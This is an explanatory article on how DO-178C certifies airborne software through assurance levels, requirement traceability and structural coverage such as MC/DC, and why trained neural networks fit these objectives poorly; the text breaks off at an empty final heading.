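# What safety certification requires developers to understand about software, and how neural networks compare

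## Background: how critical software is certified and what a neural network is

Safety certification is the process by which a public authority decides that a product, such as an airliner, train or car, does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. When software controls part of the product, the authority also needs evidence about the software. For decades, most of that evidence has concerned how developers specified, wrote, reviewed and tested the code. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a set of numbers, often a very large set, that a training procedure has fitted to example data. Neural networks fit this approach to certification badly because no engineer derives those numbers from a requirement. Manufacturers still want to use them because they handle tasks that are very hard to program by hand, such as finding a runway or a pedestrian in a camera image.

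Civil aviation has particularly detailed requirements for certifying conventional software. Its main document on software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished in 2011. Standards for railways and road vehicles follow a similar logic but use their own scales of rigour, called safety integrity levels (SIL) for railways and automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) for road vehicles.

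### From hazard to assurance level

The reasoning starts with the aircraft, well before anyone writes code. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers work out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped or went wrong, and grade the worst effect. Manufacturers of large aeroplanes can use the grades in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration. A catastrophic failure condition would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one could seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew, or overload the crew so badly that they could not be relied on to do their tasks. Major conditions significantly reduce safety margins and may injure people, while minor ones slightly reduce comfort or add to workload. The lowest grade is for conditions that have no effect on safety.

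The severity of a failure depends only on its effect, not on whether regulations require the function. Regulations require position lights, whose failure may be no more than minor, but not autopilots, which can have catastrophic failure conditions. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that malfunction and unintended function (behaviour that no requirement calls for) are often more serious than loss of function. If an autopilot switches itself off, a pilot can take over, but if it pitches the nose down near the ground, the pilot may not have time to respond.

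The grade determines the assurance level, which is how much rigour the developers must apply. DO-178C has five levels, which *DesCert* (2022), a work on designing software for certification, matches to the possible effects of software misbehaviour: Level A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no effect. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) gives passenger entertainment as an example of Level E.

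The level determines which objectives apply. An objective is a statement that the developer must show to be true, such as that the requirements are accurate and consistent. DO-178C arranges its objectives in ten tables, whose titles appear in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014). The tables start with planning, then cover checks of the requirements, design, code and tests, and end with quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority.

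A separate safety assessment determines the software's level; DO-178C does not govern that choice. Holloway and Graydon (2018), who reconstructed the standard's underlying argument for the FAA in *Explicate ’78*, stress how important the choice is. If the assessment wrongly assigns Level D to potentially catastrophic software, the developers can meet every objective for that level and still be more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them.

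### What each level requires

Much of the standard is based on high-level and low-level requirements. High-level requirements specify what the software must do as seen from the system around it, while low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. Traceability means recorded links, in both directions, between requirements, design, code and tests.

From Level C upwards, the objectives also include structural coverage, a measure of how much of the code the requirement-based tests exercise. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement, and decision coverage requires them to make every decision in the code come out both true and false. The most demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

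The objective counts in the table come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025). The rows below them are based on Holloway and Graydon and, for the coverage measures, on *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst effect of failure | Catastrophic | Hazardous | Major | Minor | None |
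| Number of objectives | 71 | 69 | 62 | 26 | 0 |
| High-level requirements traced and tested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low-level requirements, code review, statement coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Decision coverage | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| MC/DC | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The number of objectives rises unevenly from one level to the next. Level A adds only two objectives to Level B, namely MC/DC and a check that the binary code corresponds to the source. Level B adds seven to Level C and also requires someone independent of the developer to carry out a dozen of the checks. Level C adds 36 to Level D, just over half of the full set.

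Level D requires little insight into the design. The developers must show that the high-level requirements comply with and trace to the system requirements, and that the finished program meets the high-level requirements on the computer it will run on, including when inputs are abnormal. They also need version control and quality assurance. But they do not have to write low-level requirements, and the objectives for checking source code do not apply, as *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process* (2020) notes. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance on airborne software from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), excludes the design description and source code of Level D software from the data that define the approved product. The authority can treat such a program almost as a black box. Most of the conventional evidence that a neural network cannot supply is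 required only at Level C and above.

### Systematic failure and the missing failure rate

The FAA's guidance says how improbable each grade of failure condition should be, on average, per flight hour: on the order of one in a billion or less for a catastrophic condition, one in ten million for a hazardous one, and one in a hundred thousand for a major one. Engineers can calculate such probabilities for mechanical and electronic parts, which have random failures. The parts wear out or break at rates that engineers can measure and combine to get a figure for the whole system.

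Software fails because of mistakes in its specification, design or code, not because it wears out. Every copy contains the same mistake, which can cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. This is called a systematic failure. A second identical computer protects an aircraft against a broken chip but not against a wrong line of code, since both computers will execute that line at the same moment. One practical consequence, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*, is that there is no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors.

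The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems with few functions. For complex systems, it considers such testing either impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would require too many tests. Directly observing a failure rate of one in a billion hours would also take far more flying than any test programme can provide. For complex systems, the FAA instead relies on development assurance, which it defines as all the planned and systematic actions used to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. DO-178C applies this approach to software.

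The hazard analysis sets tolerable rates of failure, but the evidence concerns only correctness, and the higher levels merely require more of it. Rushby finds it puzzling why more evidence of correctness should make a lower failure rate credible. The answer he favours, which he credits to Littlewood and others, is to treat the evidence as support for the claim that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it runs. One can assign this claim a probability without accepting it as certain, and it is reasonable to think the probability is higher for software that has met the Level A objectives than for software that has met only those of Level B. One can then estimate the probability of failure from the probability of perfection.

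This rationale comes from outside the standard, which contains surprisingly little of its own. Holloway and Graydon found many places where neither DO-178C nor its companion volume of explanations explains why a set of objectives should be enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a comprehensive rationale. Its members broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but agreed little about why, and even less about why a given objective belongs at a given level. This makes any comparison with neural networks harder, because it is difficult to judge whether new evidence serves the purpose of an existing objective when nobody recorded that purpose.

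Software that meets its requirements is safe only if those requirements cover everything needed for safety, and DO-178C leaves that to the system engineers. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the code met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe because they allowed a flight-control function to repeatedly push the nose down based on the reading of a single faulty sensor.

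### Law, standard and means of compliance

The law that applies here is section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes, not DO-178C. The FAA amended that section in its final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), and Europe has a largely matching text. The regulation requires that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable and not result from any single failure, and it sets weaker limits for lesser harms. It does not prescribe how to write or test a program.

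DO-178C is a commercial standard that industry and regulators wrote together. The FAA and EASA have each published guidance that recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, which is a method the authority accepts for showing that a product meets a legal safety requirement. Both agencies say it is not the only acceptable means, and an applicant may propose another. EASA allows an alternative if it meets the relevant requirements, ensures an equivalent level of software safety, and has the agency's approval for the product in question.

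A manufacturer does not break the law if its neural network cannot satisfy an objective of DO-178C, and it may offer different evidence instead. Showing that this evidence is equivalent is hard. Under DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of the current standard, an applicant who wanted to replace an objective had to show that the new method satisfied the objective's "intent", and Rushby observed that the intent of most objectives is not stated explicitly anywhere.

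### Design understanding

Together, the objectives that apply from Level C upwards require design understanding, which means being able to say why each part of an implementation is there and to show that nothing unintended is present. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014), Romanski, who ran a verification company, summarised this requirement in three words. Code must be *sufficient*, meaning it implements all the intended behaviour, and *correct*, meaning it gives the expected results. It must also be *necessary*, so if tests derived from the requirements leave some code unexecuted, either the requirements are incomplete or the program contains behaviour that nobody specified.

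Suppose a ground-proximity warning system sounds an alarm when height is below 500 feet and the descent rate is above 1,500 feet per minute. An auditor who asks why the figure is 500 can follow recorded links from the code to a low-level requirement, then to a high-level requirement about how much time a pilot needs, and finally to the hazard of flying into the ground. If the auditor finds a third condition in the code that traces to no requirement, it may be an unintended function. Design understanding in this sense consists of records and tests that other people can check, so it does not depend on any one engineer understanding the whole program.

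### What a neural network is

A neural network could do the same job as the warning rule. In the standard form, described in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), nodes are arranged in layers, and links run from each layer to the next. Each link has a weight, and each node has a bias. A node multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its link, adds up the products and the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function, a fixed rule that converts the sum into the node's output. A common activation function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

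Suppose a toy network has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. The inputs are descent rate and height, each scaled from 0 to 1. The aircraft is descending fairly fast (0.6) close to the ground (0.2).

- First hidden node, with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0: 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 + 0 = 1.0, which the activation leaves at 1.0.
- Second hidden node, with weights −1 and 1 and bias 0.1: −1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.3, which the activation turns into 0.
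- Output, with weights 1.5 and −2 and bias −0.5: 1.5 × 1.0 − 2 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.0.

If the alarm is set to sound for any score above zero, it sounds in this case. For a slow descent (0.1) at a good height (0.9), the same arithmetic gives −2.3, so the alarm does not sound. Nine numbers, six weights and three biases, determine everything this network does. Practical networks may have millions of weights and biases.

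An algorithm sets these numbers, rather than engineers. In supervised learning, engineers collect labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the right answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights and biases to bring the outputs closer to the labels. If the label for the first situation above is an urgency of 0.8, the output of 1.0 is too high by 0.2, and the squared error is 0.04. The algorithm calculates how steeply this error rises with each weight. For the weight of 1.5, the slope is 2 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.4, so the algorithm might lower the weight by a tenth of the slope, to 1.46. With the other weights unchanged, the output becomes 0.96. The output weight of −2 stays the same because its node contributed nothing in this case. A real algorithm changes all the weights together and repeats the step over many examples. The engineers then use a second set of examples to tune the model and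 a third, the test set, to evaluate it.

After training, the developer can freeze the model so that its weights and structure do not change in service. Agogino and colleagues call this a static model. A manufacturer may later retrain the model on data from operation, but this produces a new frozen model that replaces the old one.

A trained neural network can run deterministically, though people often cite randomness as the reason such a model is hard to certify. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that DO-178C breaks down for AI because AI systems are non-deterministic, and notes that with sampling even a fixed model may give different outputs for identical inputs. This describes language models as companies commonly run them. The network computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software around it draws one at random. Developers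 can replace the draw with a rule that always takes the most likely candidate. A network that classifies images or estimates a distance normally involves no draw, and computes its output by multiplication, addition and a fixed activation function. Training usually does involve chance, for instance in the starting values of the weights, but it ends before the model enters service. Some parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits of a result, but engineers can control that as well.

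So a frozen model normally gives the same answer when a tester runs the same case twice. Zietsman's other reason is stronger, and it applies even to a perfectly repeatable network. The requirements specify neither the training process nor the weights, so there is no low-level design to trace. The toy network always returns the same score for the same descent, but the value of 1.46 for one of its weights can't be traced to any requirement.

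## Tracing every requirement to code, and where the trace stops in a network

Developers build trace links from each requirement to the finished program. Suppose a the requirement is that a warning horn must sound when the landing gear is up and either the aircraft is low or its flaps are in the landing position. Flaps are wing panels that pilots extend to fly slowly, so fully extended flaps suggest that the crew is about to land.

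### From system requirement to object code

The chain begins with a system requirement that the aircraft warn the crew if they are about to land with the gear up. Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement, which specifies the software's inputs (gear position, height and flap angle), its output (the horn) and the relation between them. They then design the program's structure and write low-level requirements, which add details such as the height that counts as low.

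Programmers write source code from the low-level requirements, and a compiler translates it into object code, the binary instructions that the aircraft's computer executes. Testers write test cases from the requirements rather than from the code, run them against the object code, and record which requirement each case checks.

The source code for the horn might look like this:

```
1  if (height_valid) h = height;            // LLR-4
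2  low = (h < 500);                         // LLR-1
3  flaps_set = (flap_angle >= 30);          // LLR-2
4  horn = gear_up && (low || flaps_set);    // LLR-3
5  if (airspeed > 200) horn = false;
```

In line 4, `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". The text after the slashes is a comment, which has no effect on the program. According to *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018), a trace is typically a comment like this one, which engineers usually add by hand. The comment does not prove that the line is right, but whoever writes it has to think of a justification. Developers may add traces at any stage, even after finishing the code, as long as the final set of documents is coherent.

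A trace table collects the links:

| System requirement | High-level requirement | Low-level requirement | Source line | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYS-1: warn the crew before a gear-up landing | HLR-1: sound the horn when the gear is up and the height is low or the flaps are in the landing position | LLR-1: height is low below 500 feet | 2 | 499 feet counts as low, 500 feet does not |
| SYS-1 | HLR-1 | LLR-2: flaps are in the landing position at 30 degrees or more | 3 | 30 degrees counts, 29 degrees does not |
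| SYS-1 | HLR-1 | LLR-3: horn on if gear up and (height low or flaps set), otherwise off | 4 | Gear up at 400 feet: horn. Gear down at 400 feet: silence |
| None | None | LLR-4: if the height reading is invalid, keep the last valid one | 1 | Reading fails at 2,000 feet: height stays at 2,000 |
| None | None | None | 5 | None |

Test coverage of LLR-3 would require more combinations than these two. Each source line also corresponds to a group of instructions in the object code. Developers of Level A software have to check that correspondence, because a compiler can insert instructions that no source line contains.

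### Missing functions and unintended functions

Reading the table from left to right reveals missing functions. If the programmer had forgotten the flaps, LLR-2 would have no source line beside it, and an engineer would notice the gap without having to think of a flight in which the missing code would matter.

Following the table from right to left catches unintended functions, such as line 5. A programmer might have added that line during flight trials to silence the horn on fast, low passes, and then left it in. Tests based on the requirements might well miss it, since no requirement mentions airspeed and testers would have no reason to vary the speed. But the line has no requirement beside it in the table, so someone has to explain it. The team can delete the line or, if it serves a real need, add the missing requirement, which the safety engineers will then see.

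The same check applies between levels of requirements. NASA's software handbook recommends tables of links in both directions, partly to ensure that every software requirement has a higher-level requirement as its source or reason.

Tracing that isn't detailed enough can miss code that no requirement justifies. If the programmer had put one comment, "HLR-1", above all five lines, line 5 would have appeared justified. A code reviewer would then have to notice it, or a coverage measurement would have to show that no test had made its condition true.

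### Derived requirements

LLR-4 has no parent either, but for a legitimate reason. The program has to do something when the height sensor fails, and HLR-1 does not say what. A requirement that comes from such a design decision, rather than from a higher-level requirement, is called a derived requirement. DO-178C allows derived requirements, but developers must pass each one to the people doing the safety assessment. This rule applies to derived high-level requirements at Level D and above, and to derived low-level requirements at Level C and above.

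The safety engineers need to see them because their hazard analysis considered only the behaviour in the system requirements. LLR-4 looks to a programmer like tidy handling of bad data, but a safety engineer might notice that if the sensor fails at 2,000 feet, the program will keep using 2,000 feet all the way to the ground. If the crew has also forgotten the flaps, the horn will stay silent. The engineer might ask for a different rule, such as treating the height as low once the sensor's reading has been invalid for a few seconds.

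### The same steps for a network that reads camera images

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, designed a hypothetical system that does a comparable job with a camera, recognising airport signs while an aircraft is taxiing. They suggest Level C for a version that warns the crew when the aircraft approaches a "do not enter" sign and applies the brakes if the crew does not react.

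The upper part of the chain works as usual, and an auditor can check each step. One system requirement is to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away. For the network, the designers restated this as recognising signs between 10 and 30 pixels high in a 128 by 128 pixel image. They likewise allowed the whole system 500 milliseconds to detect a sign and the network 100 milliseconds to process an image.

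The next step should be low-level requirements from which a programmer could write a sign detector. These would have to define in pixel values what a sign looks like from every angle and in every light. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that such requirements generally cannot exist for the tasks people give to neural networks, because if engineers could break the task into parts they understood, they could program it by hand and would not need a network. On this view, the requirements are missing because of the task as much as the technology.

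The designers instead trained a network on labelled images. The inference code, which runs the network on the aircraft, consists mostly of loops that do the network's arithmetic. Each line of these loops can be traced to a description of the model, such as an entry giving the size of a layer. But the same code, loaded with different weights, could recognise cats instead of signs. Training changes the weights but not the code, so even a complete set of traces for the code gives no information about how the program recognises signs.

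Suppose the network has learned from its training images to ignore signs with snow behind them. Like line 5, this makes the warning fail under a condition nobody asked for. No line of code causes the failure, and probably no single weight does either, because the behaviour arises from many weights together. Cofer writes in *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns* that in current practice developers associate unintended behaviour with an identifiable piece of the program, whereas in a learned system it may emerge from the training data.

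Developers also cannot trace requirements down to parts of the network. The network must be able to detect at least three signs in one image, but no part of it corresponds to that requirement, so a traceability table would show no gap if training had failed to produce the ability. Developers can only test whether the network has it. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that developers cannot use traceability to show that a learned model's implementation is complete.

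*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) asked whether trace links for a pedestrian detector should point to specific parts of the network or to the images that trained it. Later proposals mostly link requirements to the data and the training process, which are part of learning assurance.

### How the industry has stated the problem

In 2019, EUROCAE and the standards body SAE International set up a joint committee on machine learning in aviation, called WG-114 by EUROCAE and G-34 by SAE. Its first publication was a statement of concerns, which SAE issued as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) and EUROCAE as *ER-022*. The document compares existing standards with a typical machine-learning project to identify where and why the standards cannot be relied on.

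SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarises the committee's concerns. In conventional engineering, humans design software for other humans to understand and audit, and the source code traces to functional requirements. In machine learning, the machine develops the low-level design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that the statement of concerns concluded that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. This conclusion leaves room to keep most of those methods and add to them.

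In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace, who served on the committee that wrote DO-178C, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" for learned models. He argues that neither the model's elements (layers, neurons and weights) nor the individual lines of code are design choices that trace back to specific requirements.

Engineers can explain some parts of a neural network by pointing to a requirement or a design decision. In the sign detector, the input layer accepts images of 128 by 128 pixels because a requirement gives that size. The designers also gave the network four standard box shapes for outlining signs, which they chose to match the most common sign sizes in the training data. But these choices account for very little of the network's behaviour, and nobody can explain the weights in the same way.

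### Treating the trained model as the detailed design

A trained model specifies every operation and every weight, which is enough detail for a programmer to write source code from it. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) therefore propose fitting a network into the existing chain by using the trained model as the low-level requirements. They point to DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, which already lets developers write code directly from a design model.

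On this reading, the object code traces to the source code and the source code to the model, while the high-level requirements still trace to the system requirements. Only the link between the model and the high-level requirements is broken. This has no consequences at Level D, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there.

They do apply at Level C. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) analysed 23 objectives for a Level C version of the sign detector. They reported that they had met 14 directly. Another four concern testing the executable code, and they covered these by testing the model instead. They could not meet the remaining five, and used the system's architecture to justify not meeting them. Two of those five are tracing objectives, which require developers to identify the derived low-level requirements and to trace low-level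 requirements to high-level ones.

The architecture has two networks of different designs and a monitor that suppresses the output when they disagree. This may stop a wrong answer from reaching the crew, but it does not explain why either network gives its answers. The argument also depends on treating each network as Level D within a Level C system. EASA's present position seems to rule that out because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a machine-learning component gets no reduction in level simply for being part of a larger system.

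Only one link is broken, but it is the one that exposes unintended functions in the design. Suppose the landing-gear programmer had written a low-level requirement for line 5, "no horn above 200 knots". The code would then trace to the design, but the new requirement would trace to no higher-level requirement. The developers would have to declare it as derived, and the safety engineers would probably reject it. A trained network may contain many such rules. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to identify them, so the developers have nothing to pass to the safety assessment.

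The proposal also changes how developers check the design. For the horn, engineers can read LLR-1 to LLR-3 and work out that together they satisfy HLR-1 at every height and flap angle. For the sign detector, the evidence that the "low-level requirements" comply with the high-level ones is a set of test results, which covers only the images in the test set.

### Semantics preservation: from the trained model to the aircraft

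Most recent progress has been on the lower part of the chain, from trained model to deployed code. Developers train a network on powerful computers with software that would be hard to certify, then rewrite it for a small processor on the aircraft, which can introduce errors. Semantics preservation means showing that the deployed code still computes the same function as the trained model, either exactly or closely enough to keep the properties engineers verified after training. The joint committee's draft standard, ED-324, includes this as an objective. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as still under development, and Zietsman gives December 2026 as its target date.

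*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) sets a numerical limit on how far the deployed code's outputs may differ from the trained model's. Its main test case is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight from flight data. On 4,288 test samples, the trained model had an average error of 0.053, and its designers allowed up to 0.07. That leaves the programmers a margin of 0.017. If no output of the deployed code differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017, the average error cannot exceed 0.07.

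They calculated a margin of this kind for eight measures of accuracy and kept the smallest, 0.008. Then they ran the code on an embedded processor with 32-bit numbers, the same precision as in training. The largest difference on any sample was 0.0000007, less than a ten-thousandth of the margin. They also tried less precise number formats, which save memory, on a server. Integers of 16 and 14 bits stayed within the margin, while those of 12 and 10 bits did not. A second network, which computes the loads on an aircraft, also passed at 32 bits.

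In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) later built most of the chain from requirements to code for a weight estimator that they assumed to be Level C. The network takes 14 flight parameters at each of 25 moments during take-off. The team treated the network's requirements as high-level requirements, described the trained model in a standard file format, drew its algorithm in a formal modelling tool and generated the code from that.

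This time the deployed code had to reproduce the trained model's output to the last bit. Eight of nine combinations of processor, number format and compiler settings did so on every test input. In the ninth, the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which round the result once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting removed the difference.

*Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) presents a new compiler for networks that need special hardware. The usual compiler makes so many transformations that engineers struggle to follow them. The new one saves a separate output after each step, so an engineer can trace a network's matrices to the binary files. The researchers demonstrated it in simulation on LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network.

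There is still no agreement on where the weights belong in this chain. DO-178C allows "parameter data items", files of values that influence a program's behaviour without changing its code. The 2026 helicopter project stores its weights in such a file so the team can retrain the network without changing the code. Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected this option in 2022 because the standard requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they considered impossible for a large network. The helicopter team made the code robust to any weights within a stated bound and arranged to manage the file separately, but neither step resolves that objection.

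Both helicopter projects compared the two versions of the network on samples, which limits what the comparisons establish. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a test set may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for checking an implementation, and suggests that future work might prove the margin instead.

A proof of that kind would still show only that the code matches the trained model, so any unintended function in the model would also be in the code. The requirements for the weight estimator call for an average error below 3% of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. They do not give the correct output for any particular input, which Valot and colleagues say is impossible when a model is fitted to data. The network's average error was 1.9% on 2,110 test samples. If it had learned a false rule that made it wrong by 30% on ten of those samples, the average error would have risen to only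 about 2.0%, and the deployed code would have reproduced all ten errors exactly.

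## Measuring how much of the design the tests exercise

A trace link records an engineer's judgement that a piece of code serves a requirement, and that judgement can be wrong. Structural coverage adds a second check based on running the program. Once every requirement has at least one test, testers run the tests while a tool records which parts of the code execute. Someone then has to explain any part that no test reached.

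DO-178B and its successor do not accept coverage obtained by reading the code and inventing an input that reaches each line. If a coverage gap calls for a new test, testers have to write it from a requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains that someone who writes tests from the code tends to take whatever the code does as the expected result. They also cannot notice a function that the programmer left out.

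### What a gap can mean

NASA's *SWE-189*, the code coverage page in the agency's software handbook, lists four explanations for a gap in coverage. The landing-gear horn can illustrate all of them.

The simplest explanation is a missing test. If no test simulated a failed height sensor, the program never had to keep its last valid reading. LLR-4 requires that behaviour, so the testers add the missing test.

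Line 5 of the program, the airspeed check that traces to no requirement, also leaves a gap in test coverage. If the test rig always supplies a speed of, say, 150 knots, the instruction that silences the horn never runs. As with the missing trace, the team can either write the missing requirement or delete the line as extraneous code. Extraneous code that cannot run in any configuration of the product is called dead code.

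Deactivated code is code that developers deliberately included for another configuration, such as a variant of the aircraft with different flaps. They can keep it, but they need to make sure it cannot run by accident on this aircraft.

In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, a study for the FAA, Chilenski (2001) reports that the most common cause he had noticed for gaps in test coverage was an undocumented design or coding decision. Most of these decisions should have become derived requirements. He therefore regards coverage mainly as a check on the development process, and only secondarily as a way to find errors in the product.

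### Statement, decision and MC/DC coverage

The three measures in DO-178C require different amounts of testing for a line such as line 4 of the horn program, "gear up and (height low or flaps set)". The whole expression is a decision, and its three parts are conditions, meaning true-or-false expressions that contain no "and", "or" or "not".

Any single test achieves statement coverage of line 4, because it executes the line. Decision coverage takes two tests, one for each outcome. The two in the trace table are enough, because at 400 feet the horn sounds with the gear up and stays silent with the gear down. But if the flaps are retracted in both tests, the program would pass even if the programmer had forgotten to include the flaps in the code.

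MC/DC requires every condition and every decision to take both values, and it also requires evidence that each condition can affect the outcome independently. In the original form of the measure, this evidence is a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it. Line 4 has the form A and (B or C), which has eight possible combinations:

| A: gear up | B: height low | C: flaps set | Horn | Test |
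|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | Off | |
| False | False | True | Off | |
| False | True | False | Off | 1 |
| False | True | True | Off | |
| True | False | False | Off | 2 |
| True | False | True | On | 3 |
| True | True | False | On | 4 |
| True | True | True | On | |

Four tests are enough. Tests 1 and 4 differ only in the position of the gear, and the horn is off in test 1 and on in test 4, so this pair shows the effect of A. In the same way, tests 2 and 4 show the effect of B, and tests 2 and 3 show the effect of C. Tests 1 and 4 are already in the trace table, so the testers have to add only tests 2 and 3.

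MC/DC generally requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, whereas testing every combination requires 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues mention airborne code with decisions of more than 36 conditions. For 36 independent conditions, MC/DC requires at least 37 tests, while testing every combination at 100 tests per second would take almost 22 years.

Chilenski estimated how likely a given number of tests is to expose wrong logic. Three conditions have eight combinations, and the horn could be on or off for each, so there are 256 possible rules. Four tests settle four of the eight outcomes and leave 16 rules that would pass. All but one of these are wrong, so the chance of detecting an error is 1 − 15/256, or about 94%. The same calculation gives 75% for two tests, the minimum for decision coverage, and 50% for one.

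These percentages are calculated as if every wrong rule were equally likely, so they depend only on the number of tests. Four tests with the gear down would also score 94%, although a program that never sounded the horn would pass them all. The better argument for MC/DC is that its pairs catch mistakes programmers actually make. If the programmer leaves any one of the three conditions out of line 4, at least one of the four MC/DC tests fails.

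Even so, testers measure coverage on the code as written, so coverage doesn't reveal missing code. If the programmer had forgotten to check the flaps, the decision would have only two conditions, and tests 1, 2 and 4 would give it full MC/DC without exposing the mistake, so testers have to derive test 3 from the requirement.

### What MC/DC finds and what it costs

Measuring coverage can expose an error in a program that has passed every test. In an example from Hayhurst and colleagues, the requirement is "A and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer types B in place of A. The program passes four requirement-based tests. Coverage analysis shows that these tests don't fully exercise the logic, and the program fails one of the tests that would fill the gap (A true, B false, C true).

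Companies are reluctant to release their test results, so there is little published data on real projects. *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion* (Dupuy and Leveson, 2000) describes the most detailed case, the software that controls the orientation of HETE-2, a scientific satellite. The program had about 6,000 lines, and a failure could have caused the loss of the satellite. Dupuy and Leveson tested it against its specification in a simulator, measured the coverage, and then added tests to fill the gaps.

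Most of the gaps were in code for handling errors, since no test had simulated a failed sensor. Some were dead code, including a function that limited the commands sent to the satellite's magnetic coils, which another function already did. One was a switch between operating modes that the specification did not mention.

Another gap led to the discovery of a real fault. The program once recorded the solar panels as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. The developers later gave each of the four panels its own bit, so "all deployed" became 15, but parts of the code still compared the value with 1. As a result, when the panels were deployed, the program calculated the satellite's motion as if they were stowed. The difference was too small to notice in the simulator. The added tests also found a crash in the code that handles a faulty magnetometer choice.

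The coverage work took about 40% of the total testing time. Dupuy and Leveson found MC/DC not much harder to achieve than decision coverage, because only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, and the two measures are the same for a decision with a single condition.

The case supports structural coverage in general more strongly than it supports MC/DC. Decision coverage would have been enough to find the solar-panel fault. Dupuy and Leveson describe one problem that only MC/DC revealed, and it would have done no damage. They studied only one program and did not test whether spending the same hours on more specification-based tests would have found as much.

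Airborne software has a similar mix of decisions. In Chilenski's data from five Level A systems, about 81% of some 20,000 logical expressions had a single condition. Most of the cost of MC/DC comes from the rest, which may be why opinions of it differ so much. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

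### Why one input can cover a whole network

The code that runs a network on an aircraft has very few decisions. For a layer of hidden nodes, it looks roughly like this:

```
for each node in the layer:
    sum = bias[node]
    for each input:
        sum = sum + weight[node][input] * value[input]
    if (sum < 0) sum = 0
    output[node] = sum
```

The toy warning network from the first section has two hidden nodes. For a descent rate of 0.6 and a height of 0.2, their sums are 1.0 and −0.3. The "if" is therefore false for one node and true for the other, and both loops run and finish. This one input achieves statement and decision coverage of the code above. Because the "if" has only one condition, the input also achieves MC/DC.

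Larger networks behave the same way. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage. They conclude that a network can meet DO-178C's coverage objectives but that the result is not representative, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights and hardly at all on the flow of the code. Measuring coverage still has some use for the inference code, since it would reveal a routine for a type of layer that the network does not have. But the same code could also reach 100% coverage with the weights of a network that had learned nothing.

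Coverage is informative for conventional code because, as Chilenski puts it, each decision in the code represents a real situation that the developers thought needed special handling. If no test reaches one side of a decision, either the testers overlooked that situation or the developers handled something that nobody had asked for. A network also treats some situations differently from others, but these distinctions are in its weights, so tests can miss one and still execute every line. If a sign detector has learned to ignore signs with snow behind them, it runs the same instructions for those images as for any others. Cofer accordingly lists unintended behaviour, missing requirements and insufficient data as things that structural coverage of a network cannot detect.

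### Counting neurons instead of lines

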